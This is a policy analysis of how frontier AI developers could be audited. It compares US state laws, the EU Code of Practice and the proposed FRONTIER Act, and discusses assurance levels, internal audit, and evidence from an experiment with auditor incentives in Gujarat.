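Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as using the same template. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the earlier California and New York laws rely mainly on what developers choose to examine and disclose. The Illinois law also requires independent verification.

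Two California bills deal with auditors and certifiers. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers could use the certificate as a defence in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Either bill could improve the supply or conduct of auditors, but neither focuses on preserving the evidence they would need.

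The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 required large developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records while the model was in use and for five years afterwards. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law, whose retention rule covers only information that a developer redacts.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years, and to give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. A description is less useful to an auditor than the transcripts, which the auditor could rescore.

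Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of these models. It can demand documents, ask for access to a model's source code, and either evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 covers internal controls and an external auditor. It is voluntary, so it does not give officials a legal right to see a company's records.

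The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Congress has not passed, has the strongest rules on records. It would require two kinds of outside check. One is an annual audit of whether a large developer followed its framework. A large developer is one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Much of the wording matches the Illinois act, but the auditor would have access to staff and systems as well as materials.

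A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether its framework and practices were adequate. The verifier would report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, at least every six months. The verifier and the developer would both have to keep the report and its supporting materials for five years, and federal officials could see all of it unredacted. A transcript that the verifier never used would probably fall outside this rule, so a developer could still discard runs that nobody had asked about.

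| Rule | Outside check | Evaluation records the developer must keep | Who may inspect records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | None by name; only the audit report and redacted information | The auditor; officials may see the audit report with redactions |
| California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | No compulsory audit | None by name; redacted information | No auditor with a legal right of access |
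| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (2025 bills) | Voluntary certification; a register of auditors | No general rule for developers | Depends on the certifying body or on the law that requires the audit |
| EU Code of Practice and AI Act | Evaluation by the Commission or its experts | A description of evaluations and results, for at least ten years | The Commission |
| White House accord | External auditor, by voluntary agreement | No enforceable rule | Whoever the company admits |
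| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Compliance audit; for the largest developers, also an assessment of adequacy | Assessment reports and supporting materials, for five years | The verifier, the Commerce Department and the US attorney general |

The bill's future is uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that its sponsors introduced it on 23 July and the House referred it to two committees. As introduced, it would have barred states from adding obligations on third-party audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, released an outline under which more protective state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.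 Trahan's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

### Following a framework and reducing risk

The FRONTIER Act's two checks correspond to a compliance audit, which tests whether the developer followed its framework, and a performance audit, which tests whether the framework reduces the risk. The two are easy to confuse.

Suppose a framework requires ten attempts at each hacking task before a release. The developer makes all ten, saves every transcript and reports the results correctly, so an auditor would find full compliance. But if the model usually needs 50 attempts to succeed and real attackers can make 500, the required tests have missed a dangerous ability. Conversely, a developer that forgets to sign a form has broken its rules, perhaps without making anyone less safe.

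The Illinois audit mainly checks compliance, and vague wording can make even that hard to judge. OpenAI's April 2025 update to its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, requires systems that reach the framework's High level to have "safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before deployment. If an auditor learns that one attack gets past the safeguards in 4 per cent of attempts, the clause provides no threshold for judging whether they are sufficient.

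OpenAI relies on its Safety Advisory Group to judge safeguards, so an auditor could check whether the group reviewed them, had accurate evidence and recorded its reasons. This would be worthwhile, but the main question is whether the safeguards were good enough, and there the auditor could only compare the company's own conclusion with its own standard.

An auditor could test a clause such as "Two outside teams will each spend 200 hours attacking the final configuration, and we will not release the model while any universal jailbreak they have found still works." The auditor could check the hours, the configuration and the retests. Two hundred hours may be too few, but two competent auditors would probably agree on whether the developer had followed the clause.

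A developer has a reason to avoid writing such a clause. Illinois penalises companies that break their frameworks but sets no minimum standard for what a framework promises, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. The act requires developers to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, which offers some protection if a company weakens a precise rule, but doesn't help if its rules were vague from the start.

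The FRONTIER Act's criterion for assessing adequacy is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. This is a question about performance, but it would be extremely hard to answer. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion, and the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but if the chance is 1 in 100, it is $100 billion and the model fails. No existing test could reliably distinguish between those two probabilities.

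The bill partly avoids this problem by having each would-be verifier propose its own benchmarks and methods, which the Commerce Department would have to find adequate before granting a licence. Developers would then know the criteria before the assessment. The department could revoke the licence if a model the verifier had approved turned out not to meet the standard, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give verifiers a reason to report problems, but the bill would also protect them from almost all lawsuits if a catastrophe occurred.

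Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that legislators must first define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His members have an interest in delay, but he is right that an audit needs criteria. Still, legislators need not wait for a complete set. An auditor can already check whether records are complete and whether managers saw the results, and early audits would show which parts of the frameworks are too vague to apply.

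### The four AI Assurance Levels

A law can require an audit without specifying how thorough it should be. One auditor in Illinois could spend two weeks reading documents the developer selected, while another spends six months tracing results through the developer's systems. Readers of the two reports would need some way to tell how thorough each audit was.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust, examines more of the company and works over a longer period. A simplified version of the scale follows.

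| Level | Access | Duration | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public information, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | A limited period, usually devoted to one system | Conclusions mostly about that system, and only as good as the company's information |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, covering the organisation as well as its models | Longer, because there is more to examine | Less dependence on the company's statements |
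| AAL-3 | The relevant systems, processes and risks across the company | Extended, with repeated checks as systems change | High, with few assumptions left untested |
| AAL-4 | Enough to detect important information that is false or missing | Continuous | The auditor can rule out deception large enough to matter |

A hypothetical example shows what each level might involve. Suppose a developer claims that it saves every transcript from its tests of dangerous capabilities. At AAL-1, the auditor might read the policy and inspect transcripts that the developer supplies. At AAL-2, she might interview the engineers and choose her own sample from the developer's list of runs. At AAL-3, she could compile that list herself from the computing cluster's records and test the recording software.

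At AAL-4, she would also have to rule out that someone had altered the cluster's records or run tests on machines she didn't know about. She would need an account of all the computing power the company used, and a way to confirm that nobody had falsified that account.

Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 in the near term. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and want research and pilot audits to make them so. OpenAI's November agreements, with their approved staff and selected documents, seem closer to AAL-1 than AAL-2.

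Under the proposal, auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, carry out extra reviews after a new release or serious incident, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically. This suits the evaluation pipeline because the responsible committee may stay the same for years while the test software changes every week.

The levels measure only how much an auditor could see and verify, so a careless auditor with excellent access can still miss a serious fault. The paper deals with skill separately, through accreditation and a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee auditors. Some of its contributors also work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, which might benefit from greater demand for audits. The proposal therefore deserves careful examination, though people who have assessed developers are also well placed to know what access they lacked.

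Illinois could use the assurance levels before the higher ones are feasible. Its act already requires auditors to describe their methods and the information they reviewed. If it also required them to state the level of each audit, a company could not easily present the least demanding audit as equal to a thorough one.

### Auditors inside the company

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days. At that rate, about three would be released between annual outside audits. The paper proposes that developers also employ internal auditors, as listed companies and banks already do.

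Internal auditors examine whether the organisation manages its risks properly, and report directly to the board. They can work throughout the year and, in principle, see anything in the company, including the internal messages that OpenAI's outside assessors can't read. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice have a reason to consider internal audit, because the Code requires them to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risks and for reporting the results to the board or its equivalent, but lets them decide how.

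Gomez and colleagues divide the possible scope into three layers:

- Audits of models examine what a model can do, whether the tests of it are valid and whether its safeguards work. They give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, can hold up releases and become outdated quickly.
- Audits of systems cover logging, monitoring, access controls and incident response. The necessary skills are easier to find, because they overlap with ordinary computer auditing, and the conclusions last longer.
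- Audits of governance examine who can approve a release, who can stop one and whether warnings reach the board. They are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but reveal least about the model itself.

An audit that combined all three would cost the most, but it could follow a problem from one layer to the next. In the invented example of missing transcripts, auditors examining the systems would find that the software loses records when a run hits its time limit. Auditors examining the models could check whether the lost runs might have changed the measured ability, and those examining governance could check whether managers knew of the gap when they approved the release. An auditor who looked only at governance might see a properly signed approval and miss that it was based on incomplete results.

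A developer could staff the audit function with its own employees, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues favour combinations led by an internal chief audit executive, who can bring in specialists and decide how much each one sees. A specialist in biological weapons, for example, could review one set of tests without learning how the model works. Using only employees exposes fewer secrets than outsourcing everything, but it raises more doubts about independence.

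The paper considers annual, half-yearly, quarterly and continuous audits, and quick reviews when something changes. It concludes that different subjects need different schedules. A hypothetical one-year plan might look like this.

| Subject | Timing | Who does it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do all test runs leave a transcript? | Continuous, with a quarterly review by hand | Internal auditors | Cluster records and stored transcripts |
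| Did managers receive the required results before approving a release? | Before each major release | Internal auditors | Test reports, meeting records and messages |
| Do the scorers give the right marks? | Twice a year | Internal auditors with outside specialists | A random sample of transcripts |
| Who can override a safety decision, and has anyone done so? | Once a year | Internal auditors | Policies, interviews and release records |

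Gomez and colleagues distinguish four kinds of information an auditor might need. Structural information, such as policies and organisation charts, is the least sensitive. Procedural information describes how controls should work, and operational information, such as incident records and interviews, shows how they have worked. Technical information includes evaluation results, logs and code. An auditor given only structural and procedural information could judge how a control is designed but would learn little about how it operates. The paper suggests protecting the most sensitive material with different levels of access for different auditors, secure rooms, and limits on how long or how quickly someone can read files.

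The greatest difficulty is keeping auditors independent of the teams they audit. The chief audit executive should report to the board, because a head of research who wants to launch a model has a reason to delay or soften audit findings. The board should also control the executive's pay and dismissal. Audit staff should not audit tests they helped to write, and an engineer who joins from the evaluation team should not audit that team's work for a time.

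These rules protect auditors from the rest of the staff, but not from a board that wants reassurance. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge earlier concerns that internal audit is hard to keep independent in a fast-moving company led by its founder. The auditors' reports would normally stay inside the company, so the public would learn little from them. Internal audit therefore seems better suited to finding and fixing faults than to proving to outsiders that none remain.

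Internal auditing could still make outside audits more useful. An Illinois auditor, who must already assess internal controls, could read the internal auditors' reports, repeat a sample of their checks, and ask what management did about each fault. If they had reported missing transcripts in March and the problem remained in November, she would have learned something important about how the company handles reported faults.

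### What happens when the client pays

A developer can influence its outside auditor without paying for a good result, because the auditor knows the developer can hire someone else next year. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, said on a panel with Schruers that legislators in his state are considering how to prevent this conflict of interest.

The most relevant evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator over two years. From 473 factories, they chose 233 at random for a reformed system, which made several changes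 at once:

- Each factory received an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also arranged independent measurements at factories under the ordinary system. Auditors had reported that 7 per cent of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which would be very unlikely to result from honest mistakes.

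Under the reformed system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the reformed one, so at least part of the improvement came from their incentives rather than from the use of more honest auditors. The factories then reduced their pollution, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

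This is strong evidence against letting clients choose and pay their auditors, because factories were selected for the reform at random and someone other than the auditors checked the readings. It is weaker evidence for any one part of the reform, because random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements started together. The experiment can't show how much the first two would have achieved on their own.

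Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Illinois already requires large developers to share the cost of administering its act, and could collect audit fees the same way. The state would set the fee before anyone knew the result, and a developer could not save money by choosing a less thorough auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want alternatives to payment by the client, along with standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

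Random assignment needs a large enough pool of qualified auditors. Suppose six organisations could audit a developer's tests of biological risks. Two helped to build those tests, one sells services based on the company's model, and one is fully occupied elsewhere. Only two would remain in the draw, and the developer would probably meet both again within a few years. The auditors would also depend on a handful of developers for nearly all their work, so they would have a reason to be known as easy to deal with, even if no single client could dismiss them.

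The FRONTIER Act accounts for this shortage. Very large developers would have at least a year to hire a verifier after the Commerce Department licensed the first one with room for a client. GAO would report to Congress each year on the number, capacity and independence of verifiers. More funding and training would increase the number of auditors, but until then a random draw might assign a developer to an auditor who lacks the skill to find its most serious faults. At first, it may be better for a public body to match auditors with developers, publish its reasons and rotate the auditors regularly.

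The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to reproduce in an audit of an AI developer. In Gujarat, a technician could return to the same chimney, take another reading and compare it with a numerical limit. Auditors have no comparable instrument for checking whether an AI developer's controls are adequate, or whether a model has a dangerous ability that every test has missed.

Some of an AI auditor's work does allow a similar check. A second auditor could recalculate a random fifth of the figures, trace the same runs to their transcripts, or rescore a sample without seeing the first auditor's marks. The overseer could also plant faults in a copy of the records and count how many the auditor finds. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. If a different verifier did this assessment, it would be close to a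 repeat measurement.

These checks would discourage auditors from reporting false figures or work they had not done. They would do much less to discourage generous judgements about whether a framework reduces risk, because a second expert who disagreed might be wrong. In Gujarat, auditors knew that someone might prove their readings false. If fear of exposure caused much of the improvement there, changing who chooses and pays AI auditors would make compliance audits more honest, but might have much less effect on performance audits.
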